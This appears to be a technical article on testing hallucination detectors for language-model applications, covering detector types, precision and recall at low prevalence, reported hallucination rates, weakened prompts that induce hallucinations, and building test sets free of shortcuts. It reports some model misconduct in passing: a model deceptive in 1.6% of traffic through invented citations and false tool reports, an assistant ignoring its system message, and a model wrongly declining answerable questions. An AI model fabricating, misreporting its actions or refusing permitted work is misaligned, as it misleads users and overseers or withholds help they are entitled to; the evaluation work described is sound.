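# Testing hallucination detectors with weakened prompts, and measuring them when hallucinations are rare

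## Hallucination detectors, their scores, and how rare the failures are

A hallucination is a statement in a language model's answer that is false or not supported by the sources the model was given. A hallucination detector is a program, often a second language model, that scores answers for hallucinations and flags those whose scores pass a set limit. Companies use detectors to check answers from support chatbots, search assistants and summarisation tools, to stop bad answers before users read them or to learn afterwards how many got through.

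A team that relies on a detector wants to know what share of the hallucinations it catches. Suppose 1% of the application's answers contain a hallucination. If people check 500 answers drawn at random from live traffic, they will find about five hallucinations, too few to distinguish a detector that catches half of all hallucinations from one that catches nearly all of them. So developers often produce hallucinations deliberately by removing safeguards from the application's instructions, then run the detector on the results. This gives them plenty of cases, but the detector's score on those cases can differ greatly from its score on live traffic.

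### Unsupported is not the same as false

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination as content that is factually wrong, logically contradictory or made up without a reliable basis. This works as a general definition, but people who label answers need to separate the three categories because each requires different evidence.

For example, a retailer's help page might give customers 30 days to return an item. If the assistant tells a customer 60 days, the answer contradicts the page. If it adds that refunds reach the customer's card within five working days, and no help page mentions this, the claim is unsupported even if it is true. If the help page is out of date and the real limit is now 14 days, an assistant that repeats "30 days" gives an answer that is supported but false. A checker who has only the help pages will object to the refund claim but accept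 the outdated return limit.

In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier describe a detector that the monitoring company Datadog built for applications that answer from retrieved documents. It tests faithfulness, meaning whether the answer agrees with the documents, which it assumes are correct. It distinguishes contradictions from unsupported claims, and customers who don't mind their assistant drawing on outside knowledge can turn off detection of unsupported claims. Doing so changes what counts as a hallucination, and therefore every rate and score computed afterwards.

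### The main kinds of detector

A language model used as a judge receives the question, the sources and the answer, along with instructions to look for statements that the sources do not support. Its judgments depend heavily on those instructions. Biswas and Vernier have the judge list disagreements, each with one quotation from the source and one from the answer, and ordinary code then turns the list into a yes or no. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails*, a tutorial built around a customer-support assistant, has GPT-4o score each sentence 0 or 1 on factual accuracy, relevance, policy compliance and coherence, and a sentence fails unless it scores 1 on all four. This guardrail therefore flags some sentences that are not hallucinations, such as true but off-topic ones.

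An entailment classifier is a smaller model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To detect hallucinations, it takes the source as the first text and the answer, or one sentence of it, as the second. It takes little compute to run. Biswas and Vernier call small judge models of this general type promising, but report that they begin to fail when documents and answers get long and the comparison requires several layers of reasoning.

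Another method needs no documents. The application asks the model the same question several times and measures how closely the answers agree in meaning. An invented date or name tends to change between attempts, while something the model has learned well tends to stay the same. Biswas and Vernier estimate that the extra calls increase the cost five- to tenfold. The method also misses any mistake the model makes every time, because those answers agree.

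A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer contains a hallucination. It is trained on the answering model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text. Running a probe adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have. Training one also requires labelled answers.

Judges and entailment classifiers, as used here, compare an answer with its sources. Repeated sampling and probes measure something closer to the model's uncertainty, which helps show whether a statement is false but only indirectly whether a particular help page supports it. An otherwise good probe can therefore be bad at flagging unsupported statements.

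### Four counts and the scores built from them

The example from here on is a fictional support assistant, and all its figures are invented. It answers a retailer's customers from the company's help pages and sends 100,000 answers a month. The retailer's team calls an answer hallucinated if at least one statement in it lacks support in the help pages, and sound otherwise. Each month, 1,000 answers are hallucinated and 99,000 are sound. A detector gives every answer a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score at or above its threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the hallucinated answers but would also flag more of the sound ones.

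One month of traffic then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 510 (true positives) | 490 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Sound answers | 4,950 (false positives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,460 | 94,540 | 100,000 |

The scores follow by division:

- Prevalence is the share of all answers that are hallucinated: 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.01.
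- Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 510 / 1,000 = 0.51.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound answers that the detector flags: 4,950 / 99,000 = 0.05.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated: 510 / 5,460, or about 0.093. Roughly one flag in eleven points to a real hallucination.

Precision changes with prevalence even when the detector stays the same, because it is calculated from both rows of the table, while recall and the false positive rate each use only one.

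The retailer's team doesn't have this full table. It can count the 5,460 flags, but it would have to check all 100,000 answers to fill in the rest. Instead, it tested the detector on 200 hallucinated answers collected with a weakened prompt, a version of the assistant's instructions with the safeguards against hallucination removed. The detector flagged 168 of them, a recall of 0.84. Its recall on live traffic is 0.51, but the team doesn't know this.

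Raising precision usually lowers recall, and changing a judge's instructions can shift the balance as much as changing its threshold. Biswas and Vernier ran GPT-4o as a judge with two different prompts on RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers that people had labelled by hand. Precision was 0.788 and recall 0.833 with their own prompt, compared with 0.905 and 0.681 with a prompt from another company, Patronus AI. The Patronus AI prompt led to fewer false alarms but nearly twice as many missed hallucinations, so which prompt is better depends on how much harm a missed hallucination does.

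Readers can also misread published scores that reverse the usual convention and treat accurate answers, rather than hallucinations, as the positive class. The OpenAI tutorial reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00 for its guardrail and concludes that the guardrail accurately identifies hallucinations, but its code treats accurate answers as the positive class. The recall therefore means that essentially every sentence from an accurate answer passed, and the precision means that 97% of the sentences that passed came from accurate answers. A guardrail that flagged nothing would get the same scores on a set in which 97% of the sentences came from accurate answers. Neither score gives the share of hallucinations caught, which a buyer of the guardrail would want to know.

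### What five cases can establish

A recall measured on a handful of hallucinations could have come out differently with another handful. The exact binomial confidence interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, puts limits on this. Say the detector flagged *k* of *n* hallucinations. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the recall at which a result of *k* or more would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper limit is the recall at which a result of *k* or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

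P(X ≥ k | n, p_lower) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | n, p_upper) = 0.025,

where X follows a binomial distribution. (If the detector flags none of them, the lower limit is 0; if it flags all of them, the upper limit is 1.) The calculation uses the binomial probabilities themselves and not a bell-curve approximation, which breaks down for samples this small.

Suppose the retailer's team checks 500 random answers, finds five hallucinations, and sees that the detector flagged three. The measured recall is 0.60, and the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95. If the detector had flagged all five, the lower limit would be 0.48, the solution to p⁵ = 0.025. So even a perfect result on this sample would not rule out the true recall of 0.51. The prevalence estimate is hardly more precise, since five hallucinations in 500 answers are compatible with rates from 0.33% to 2.3%, or about 330 to 2,300 hallucinated answers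 a month.

In the weakened-prompt test, the detector flagged 168 of 200 answers, which gives an interval of 0.78 to 0.89, far above 0.51. This result looks more solid than it is, because the interval accounts only for random variation among answers of the same kind, and these 200 are a different kind from the ones the team's customers get. Collecting 2,000 of them would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered on the wrong value.

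Finding even one instance of a rare failure takes a large sample. OpenAI calculates on its alignment blog that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in about 0.003% of conversations. For a sample of 500 answers to have the same chance, the failure rate would have to be about 0.6%. If the failure is much rarer than that, a team that checks 500 answers may well find none.

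### How often deployed systems hallucinate

The 1% in the example is an assumption. Real figures vary widely, partly because developers count different things. Some of the most useful figures come from OpenAI's system cards, where the company reports its tests of new models. In these cards, "hallucination" means a factual error, checked against the web, rather than a claim that the supplied documents don't support.

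For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access look for errors in the answers. The chart that goes with this test, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives two rates for each model:

| Model | Incorrect claims, minor or major | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
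|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are nearly equal only by coincidence. On these figures, an average answer from that model makes about 7.5 claims. If each claim independently had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.955^7.5). The answer rate is only 4.8% because it leaves out minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same answers. Converting from answers to statements can also change the rate. If every answer from the retailer's assistant made four statements, and every hallucinated answer contained just one unsupported statement, its hallucination rate could correctly be reported as 1% by answer or 0.25% by statement.

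The levels in the table also depend on the grading model. People who judged the same claims independently agreed with it on 75% of them, and when OpenAI looked into the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This gives some reassurance about the ranking of the models, but much less about the difference between a true rate of 3% and one of 6%.

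Later figures are mostly lower. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains, including law, tax and current events, for the version that reasons before answering, when it can browse. This rate is a share of claims, by the earlier card's definition. The update also reports that this model was deceptive in 1.6% of real production traffic. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations, making false reports about tools, and giving overconfident answers. The 1.6% therefore includes behavior other than hallucination and may leave out honest factual mistakes.

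The narrowest count comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had a model label ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The model applied the label "Fabricated Facts" to 267.7 of every 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.2 and 322.3 for GPT-5.4, or about 0.3% of answers. The traffic excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, all places where document-based assistants are common. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI calls the overall rate of fabricated facts very low and adds that its judge for this category has lower precision, so some of the 0.3% is probably false alarms.

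A newer model may not come with a newer estimate of how common hallucinations are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes hallucination tests that use conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in production and warns against reading them as production rates. The tests can show that one model errs less than another on hard cases, but not how often either hallucinates in production.

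Some systems hallucinate often. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI measured hallucination rates of 40% for gpt-5-thinking and 47% for gpt-5-main when the models could not use the web. The same models have single-digit claim error rates on everyday prompts when they can browse. Rates vary even more in medicine, where *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. That range can reflect the unit measured (sentence, extracted detail or whole summary) as well as the quality of the systems.

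Two studies of stroke care found rates in the middle of that range. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found rates of 23–25% in summaries of reports on clot-removal procedures, and almost half of the hallucinations named the wrong side for a blood vessel. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reported mean rates of 33.6% for a single language model and 20.6% for several working together. Both studies tested research systems, so their results are weak evidence about products that a company has tuned for months, but a team with a new application may well start nearer to these rates than to OpenAI's.

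Whether a team needs a weakened prompt depends on how common hallucinations are in its application. To collect 100 natural hallucinations, meaning ones that arise in ordinary use, a team would have to check about 450 random answers if its application failed as often as o3 in the table. A few people can do that in a week or two. At gpt-5-thinking's rate of 4.8%, the team would have to check about 2,100. The retailer, at 1%, would have to check 10,000, and at the 0.3% that Williams and colleagues counted, a team would have to check more than 30,000.

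## Why a weakened prompt produces clear hallucinations

Many applications rely on a few lines of instruction to stop the model from filling gaps in its sources. By deleting those lines, a developer can collect 100 hallucinations with far less work than by checking random answers. In this section, "hallucination" means a statement that the sources don't support, even if it is true, except where a study uses its own definition.

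### The Eiffel Tower demonstration

Splunk's developer guide *Preventing Out of Context Information*, which Galileo also publishes for its own monitoring product, includes a short program that shows the effect. The program imitates an assistant that answers from retrieved documents, and the user asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The retriever, which would normally search for relevant documents, returns a fixed two-sentence text saying that the tower is an iron lattice structure in Paris and that Gustave Eiffel designed it. The text deliberately omits the completion date.

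GPT-4o gets this text and the question under two prompts. The weak prompt asks for an answer "based on the context provided". Its system message (the model's standing instructions) describes the model only as a helpful assistant. The strong prompt restricts the model to the context, forbids outside knowledge, and supplies a sentence for declining if the context doesn't contain the answer.

Under the weak prompt, the model answers that the tower dates from 1889, when Paris held the World's Fair. In one version in the guide, the model adds that the tower is the most visited paid monument in the world. Under the strong prompt, the model replies that it doesn't have enough information and repeats the two facts in the text.

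The date is correct, but nothing in the text supports it. A detector that compares answers with their sources should flag the weak answer, but a fact-checker should not. A team that expected the fact-checker to flag it would wrongly record a miss. A detector that uses repeated sampling would probably not flag such a well-known date either. To get statements that are both false and unsupported, a developer has to ask about something the model can't have learned in training, such as the retailer's delivery charges.

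The demonstration shows that the contrast can occur, but it prints only single answers, so it doesn't show how often. Its two prompts also differ in several ways, so it doesn't show which difference is responsible. The missing date is not one of those differences, because the retriever leaves it out of both prompts.

### What each change does

Withholding the needed document creates the gap. If the text had included the date, the model could have found it there under either prompt. Splunk's retriever also omits the needed fact for four other subjects. For example, it returns a text on the Python programming language that praises its readability but doesn't name its creator. To do this in a real application, the team can remove a page from the search index or pick questions that no page answers.

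Models differ in how they respond when they lack the information to answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how well models answer from retrieved documents, found that many models responded to insufficient evidence with plausible statements that the documents did not support. But *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on questions about fictional, private or very recent matters and found that most had relatively low error rates. So a model may not hallucinate even when a document it needs is withheld.

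Removing the restriction to the sources lets the model answer from what it learned in training. When asked about the Eiffel Tower, it then makes true statements that the sources don't support. For the retailer's return policy, it is more likely to describe a policy that is common among retailers, which may be wrong for this one. Neither answer violates the prompt, because an instruction to base the answer on the context doesn't rule out additions. Labellers therefore have to judge the answer against the sources, not the instructions.

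Removing permission to decline takes away the easiest sound answer to a question that the sources don't cover. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, isolated this change by giving three older OpenAI models the same 50 questions with and without an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. She counted an answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. For GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

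| Type of question (10 of each) | Hallucinations without the instruction | Hallucinations with it |
|---|---|---|
| The context contains the answer | 0 | 0 (one wrongful refusal) |
| The context is empty or lacks the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The context is on the right topic but lacks the answer | 3 | 0 |
| No answer available, and the prompt demands a confident one | 5 | 0 |
| Two sources contradict each other | 10 | 0 |

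(The 1 in the second row follows from the model's overall rate of 38%, or 19 of 50.) With only ten questions of each type, the differences between rows are rough, but the middle column can still help in designing a weakened prompt. GPT-4o-mini declined nine of the ten questions in the second row without being told it could, so deleting that permission would have added almost no hallucinations there. Deleting it added more when the context looked relevant, and the most when the context offered two answers and the model could simply choose one.

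Hintsanen's second test seems to show a much larger effect. She took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and supplied no context. Without the instruction, none of the three models abstained. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time and GPT-3.5-turbo 62 times. However, she counted an answer as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", so she would have counted "I don't know" from a model without the instruction as a hallucination. She also counted correct answers as hallucinations, because no evidence supported them. Her results are therefore good evidence that newer models obey the instruction, but much weaker evidence about what they do without it.

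Demanding detail or confidence makes the model write more than its sources can support. The fourth row of the table suggests this, though its questions differ from those in the other rows. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) show the padding more clearly in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to list academic papers' authors from memory. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. Similarly, a support assistant that must always give five steps will tend to give five, even if the help page has only three.

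### An unanswerable question can be enough

A programming course on chatbot failures builds an assistant for a fictional pizzeria, Alfredo's Pizza Cafe, on an OpenAI model. Its fairly careful system message includes an instruction not to make up information when the model has too little to go on. The instructor then asks for a detailed recipe to reproduce the pizzeria's Veggie Supreme. The assistant lists ingredients and explains how to preheat the oven and roll out the dough, even though the pizzeria's documents contain no recipe.

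In a second exchange, the instructor asks whether to place a large order with this pizzeria or a rival chain. The assistant gives reasons for choosing each. None of these reasons come from the documents, and the system message had forbidden discussing other pizza chains.

Neither exchange required a weakened prompt. The recipe question combines two of the changes above, a missing document and a demand for detail, and a model trained on thousands of pizza recipes can easily make up the details. A lesson like this can't show how often a careful prompt fails, but it does mean a team can get some of its induced hallucinations from the production prompt by choosing the right questions. A hallucination under a weakened prompt might also have happened under the production prompt. To find out, the team has to ask the same question under both.

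### Why these errors are easy to label, and what they can show

A labeller has to compare every statement in an ordinary answer with the sources, which may run to many pages. But with a weakened prompt and a withheld document, the labeller knows in advance what the sources lack. If the retailer's team removes the page on delivery charges and asks what delivery to Norway costs, any amount in the answer is unsupported.

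In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models. Of these questions, 45 named something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration on it was unsupported by design, and the researchers didn't need an expert to judge those cases.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, did the same for programming. They wrote 270 requests that no code could satisfy, for instance because the requested software package has never existed, and attached a one-sentence explanation to each. A judge model saw this explanation along with the answer. On 138 answers that the researchers had also labelled by hand, the judge agreed with them 94% of the time on whether the answer was a hallucination, a refusal or correct. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers re-examined their own labels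 wherever the judge had disagreed with them.

Even these labels need a rule for answers that include a warning. Dasu and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination even if the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Such responses made up 19% of the hallucinations they found. The retailer's team would need a similar rule for an assistant that says it can't find the delivery charge but adds that the charge is usually about €10.

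Clear cases like these help check that a detector is connected properly, and the two Eiffel Tower answers make a small test. A source-based detector should flag the first and pass the second. If it flags both, it may not be receiving the retrieved text, because without that text even the refusal contains unsupported facts about the tower. If it passes both, it may be receiving text that the model did not. For example, a detector given all of the retailer's help pages, including the one withheld from the model, may accept a correct guess at the delivery charge. If it flags only the refusal, the code may be treating a high score as a sign of a good answer.

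Once the connections work, a larger set of clear cases can test whether the detector catches obvious hallucinations. If it misses an invented delivery charge, it is not ready for use. If it passes, it may still miss an answer that omits one condition from an otherwise correct description of the returns policy.

### How much prompts change hallucination rates

Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on the 270 impossible requests and on 91 similar requests that had a solution. The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They refused in only 1 of their 1,547 answers to the solvable requests, so the low refusal rate on the impossible ones is not a side effect of models trying to avoid needless refusals.

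Each request came in one of ten framings. The models hallucinated on 64% of requests when the user presented the task as an example for internal documentation, compared with 44% when the user asked a casual question and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. The gap is about 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34. Mentioning a deadline or a request from a superior led to rates in between, so social pressure doesn't seem to explain the gap. Dasu and colleagues think the rate depends on whether the task sounds already approved or still open to question.

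The interval is wide because each request appeared in only one framing, so the comparison is between different sets of 20 to 30 requests. The choice of request mattered more than the framing. Models invented details for 94% of nonexistent npm packages with plausible names (npm is the main JavaScript package registry), but for only 14% of misspelled names of real packages. Across the study, the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model explained 15%.

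In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one made-up detail, and gave them to six models. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail. With default settings, the models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, this safeguard was a single line reminding the model that the information it received might be inaccurate. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, made no significant difference.

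By these figures, deleting such a line from an application built on GPT-4o would more than double the hallucination rate on cases like these. The rate would already be 23% with the line in place because every case contains a trap, and most applications get far fewer questions of that kind.

Other changes in wording had little effect. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, asked the Qwen2.5 model 450 questions twice, first with a plain request and then with instructions to explain its reasoning, state its confidence and cite relevant information. Hallucinated answers fell from 124 (27.6%) to 101 (22.4%). Two independent samples of that size would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time by chance. Comparing the answers question by question might be more conclusive.

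Zhong and colleagues found an even smaller difference between prompts. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 1,004 papers with their standard prompt, one that stressed care and attention to detail, and one that cast the model as a seasoned expert. Their error rate is the number of names the model invented or left out, divided by the number of distinct names on the true list and the model's list combined. It was 0.864 for the standard prompt, 0.862 for the careful one and 0.868 for the expert one.

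All three versions required a list of names and offered no way to decline, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A model that couldn't recall a paper's authors could therefore only guess, however careful it was. Changing which answers the model could give had a much larger effect. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o recalled almost none of the authors, but when it could choose from four complete lists, it picked the right one about 84% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Choosing a list is easier than recalling names, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer should look at which answers a prompt allows before looking at its tone.

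### When weakening works

These results suggest that deleting a safeguard produces many hallucinations if the model was following it, the question needs information the sources lack, and the model tends to answer rather than decline. The delivery question meets the second condition once the team has withheld the page, but the other two depend on the model.

Some models answer questions they should decline even with the safeguard in place. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B rarely abstained even when the test allowed it to, including on questions it got wrong. Removing that permission would change little, because the model already hallucinates with it. In Hintsanen's test without context, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 of 100 questions it was instructed to decline.

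Other models decline to answer even when the prompt doesn't encourage it. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but Llama declined more of the rest and hallucinated on 30% of all questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. To get hallucinations from a model that tends to decline, a developer will probably have to do more than delete a line from the prompt. They could demand a confident answer, plant a false detail in the question, or even instruct the model to hallucinate.

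The production prompt may also contain little to delete. A strict instruction to decline can make a model refuse questions it could answer. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined about 26% of the time when it could have answered. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), however, a system prompt that told models to say "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient made them abstain more without significantly reducing their answers to answerable questions. Still, a team whose assistant has refused too many customers may already have softened its production prompt, and a weakened version would then differ from it only slightly.

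Much of the evidence, including the Eiffel Tower demonstration, comes from GPT-4o and models of its time. Newer models still fail under plain prompts, at least when the question contains a plausible falsehood. The best performer in the programming study was a 2026 model, MiniMax-M3, and it hallucinated on 23% of the impossible requests. According to a second-hand report from Respan, a software vendor, a 2026 follow-up to the study by Omar and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 65% for GPT-5 under the default prompt, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

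A missing fact alone seems to trigger hallucinations less dependably, judging by the low error rates Wu and colleagues found and how often some recent models decline to answer. None of these studies repeats the Eiffel Tower comparison on the newest models, so a team using one of those models can't assume that a weaker prompt will be enough. The team can easily check by asking its model a few dozen unanswerable questions under both prompts and counting the hallucinations. If the counts are about the same, weakening the prompt hasn't helped, and the team will have to change the questions or the documents instead.

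## Building the test set

A test set needs sound answers as well as hallucinated ones, and the choice of sound answers can change a detector's score as much as the choice of hallucinations. In this section, "hallucination" again means a statement that the sources don't support, unless a study uses its own definition.

### From customer queries to labelled answers

The team first draws real queries at random from its logs. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends using production data and warns against test sets that don't reproduce production traffic. Developers tend to make up complete, clearly worded questions, whereas a customer may type only "returns" or ask two things at once. The guide also recommends adding edge cases and adversarial cases, which the team should mark so it can score them separately.

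The application then answers every query under the production prompt and at least two weakened versions. The retailer's mild version no longer lets the assistant decline. Its strong version also drops the restriction to the help pages and demands a complete, confident answer. The mild version produces fewer hallucinations, but they are probably more like the ones customers get. For some queries, the team also withholds the help page that contains the answer. All three prompts must come with the same documents for a given query, or the team won't know whether the prompt or the missing page changed the answer.

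Next, people label every answer by comparing it with the documents, without knowing which prompt produced it. The prompt can't be used as the label, because a weakened prompt often gives sound answers and the production prompt sometimes gives hallucinated ones. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this problem. GPT-4 rewrote chatbot responses, once to make them faithful to their source and once to make them hallucinated. When people checked the rewrites of 100 responses, 95% of the "hallucinated" versions were hallucinated, but only 51% of the "faithful" versions were faithful.

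In OpenAI's guardrail tutorial, the model that wrote the test conversations also supplied their labels, and nobody checked those labels. The tutorial gave that model two sample conversations to imitate. In the one marked accurate, the assistant offers a full refund because the customer ordered the shirt within the last 30 days. Neither the policy nor the conversation gives the order date, so a careful labeller would have marked the answer as hallucinated.

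For each hallucinated answer, labellers also record the type of error and how obvious it is. They can use the scheme from RAGTruth, the hand-labelled set mentioned earlier. According to *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how detection benchmarks differ, RAGTruth separates contradictions from baseless additions and divides each into evident and subtle cases. For the retailer's team, an obvious error, such as an invented delivery charge, is one where the help pages don't cover the point or clearly contradict the answer. A subtle error is a statement that is nearly right but changes a condition, an exception or a degree. For example, the page may allow returns of unworn shoes within 30 days, while the answer allows returns of any shoes.

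Labellers should judge how subtle each error is before anyone runs the detector. Otherwise, they may call errors subtle because the detector missed them. They should also mark the sentence that contains each error, because a team can later combine sentence labels into a label for the whole answer but can't work out the sentence labels from that one label.

Finally, the team sets aside some of the queries for the final test and uses the rest, the development set, to adjust the judge's instructions and the threshold. It has to keep all answers to the same query in the same set, because they will share much of their wording. If one of three answers to a question about delivery to Norway is in the development set, the other two are no longer a fair test.

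### How a useless detector can get a high score

Suppose the team takes an easier route and picks 200 questions whose answers it has removed from the help pages. It collects 200 hallucinated answers with a weakened prompt and 200 sound answers to the same questions with the production prompt. Almost all the sound answers are then refusals. Say 190 of them contain a phrase like "I don't have that information", while only four of the hallucinated answers do.

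A one-line program that flags every answer without such a phrase would catch 196 of the 200 hallucinations (a recall of 0.98) and wrongly flag 10 of the 200 sound answers (a false positive rate of 0.05). Both figures are better than those of the retailer's real detector, even though the program never reads the help pages. In live traffic, where most answers are sound and few are refusals, the program would flag nearly every answer.

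A more sophisticated detector can pick up the same pattern without anyone noticing, especially if the team trained or tuned it on answers collected this way. Length and tone can have a similar effect, because a prompt that demands detail and confidence produces longer and more assertive answers. Length can also lower a detector's score. According to OpenAI's guide, judge models tend to favour longer responses, so a judge may be too lenient with the long hallucinated answers, and the test may then understate how well it detects hallucinations.

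*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of a shortcut in published results. The researchers examined detectors that use a model's internal activations, including ReDeEP, which they treat as the state of the art. The test set was RAGTruth, which combines question answering, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summaries. The researchers therefore wrote a naive rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else.

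They compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one (counting ties as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They also computed the correlation between each detector's scores and the labels:

| Detector | AUC | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule (flag data-to-text) | 0.712 | 0.449 |
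| SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled statements | 0.704 | 0.319 |
| SEP, a probe for how much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.714 | 0.336 |
| ReDeEP, scoring single tokens | 0.733 | 0.398 |
| ReDeEP, scoring longer chunks | 0.746 | 0.420 |

The naive rule nearly matches the best detector on AUC and beats every detector on correlation. Within a single task, where the rule is useless, the token version of ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text, which is worse than guessing. ReDeEP may be recognising the task, though these scores don't prove it. Information about the task is easy to find in the activations, since a simple probe trained on them identified the data-to-text task, whose prompts contain JSON, without error.

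Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame RAGTruth, which reported results for each task separately. A team can do the same for the groups in its own test set. If most of the retailer's hallucinated answers concern delivery and most of the sound ones concern returns, the overall score will partly reward a detector for recognising the topic. Separate scores for the two topics will show this.

### Removing the shortcuts

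The most important remedy is to take both sound and hallucinated answers from every prompt. Weakened prompts produce plenty of sound answers when the help pages cover the question, and the production prompt produces some hallucinated ones when they don't. If each prompt contributes as many sound answers as hallucinated ones, knowing which prompt produced an answer no longer helps a detector classify it. Sound answers from a strongly weakened prompt are especially useful because they are long and confident yet fully supported, so they can serve as hard negatives, meaning sound answers that look like hallucinations to a detector.

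It also helps to use matched pairs, each with a sound answer and a hallucinated answer to the same question, given the same documents. The 200 pairs in the bad test set above were matched too, but they failed because one answer in nearly every pair was a refusal. A good pair has two full answers. For example, both might correctly give the 30-day return limit, while one adds the unsupported claim that refunds arrive within five working days.

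To get such pairs, the team can ask the same question several times with some randomness in the model's output. *HalluLens* (2025), which reviews earlier benchmarks, cites a rise in hallucination rates from 26% to 34% when a model sampled its words instead of always choosing the likeliest. (Omar and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature in their medical cases, so the rate won't rise in every application.)

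The team can also balance the two classes directly. *HalluSAE* (2026) used 1,800 answers, half of them hallucinated, and balanced them by length, error type and question difficulty. But nobody can list every surface difference in advance, so the team should also train a trivial classifier without access to the help pages. Its inputs might be the answer's length, the number of digits and the presence of refusal phrases, or just word counts. The team trains it on some of the queries, scores it on the others, and compares its AUC with the detector's.

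With 200 answers in each class, a classifier that has learned nothing will usually score between about 0.44 and 0.56. A score of 0.8 would mean that the team needs to rebalance the set, or at least report the detector's results separately for groups such as short answers, long answers and refusals. The target may be somewhat above 0.5, because long answers make more claims and so probably contain more hallucinations in live traffic too. A set without that difference would be slightly unrealistic.

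Cruder baselines won't reveal this problem. *HalluScan* (2026) compares its detectors with random scores, a rule that flags everything, and a rule that always predicts the more common class. These baselines help in interpreting a score, but none uses the answer's text, so none can exploit a difference in wording.

### Which prompt the judge should see

A judge should get the same documents as the answering model, but it shouldn't see the weakened prompt. An instruction such as "always give a confident answer" would reveal which answers to suspect. The judge might also accept an unsupported claim because the instructions allowed it.

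The test should give the judge the same kind of input it gets in production. The judge in OpenAI's tutorial receives the help articles, the conversation so far and the assistant's message, but not the assistant's instructions. Some deployed judges do receive the application's instructions, and a team with such a judge should give it the production prompt with every answer, including answers produced with a weakened prompt. If the production prompt contains facts, such as opening hours, they count as a source, and the judge needs them even if it doesn't receive the rest of the prompt.

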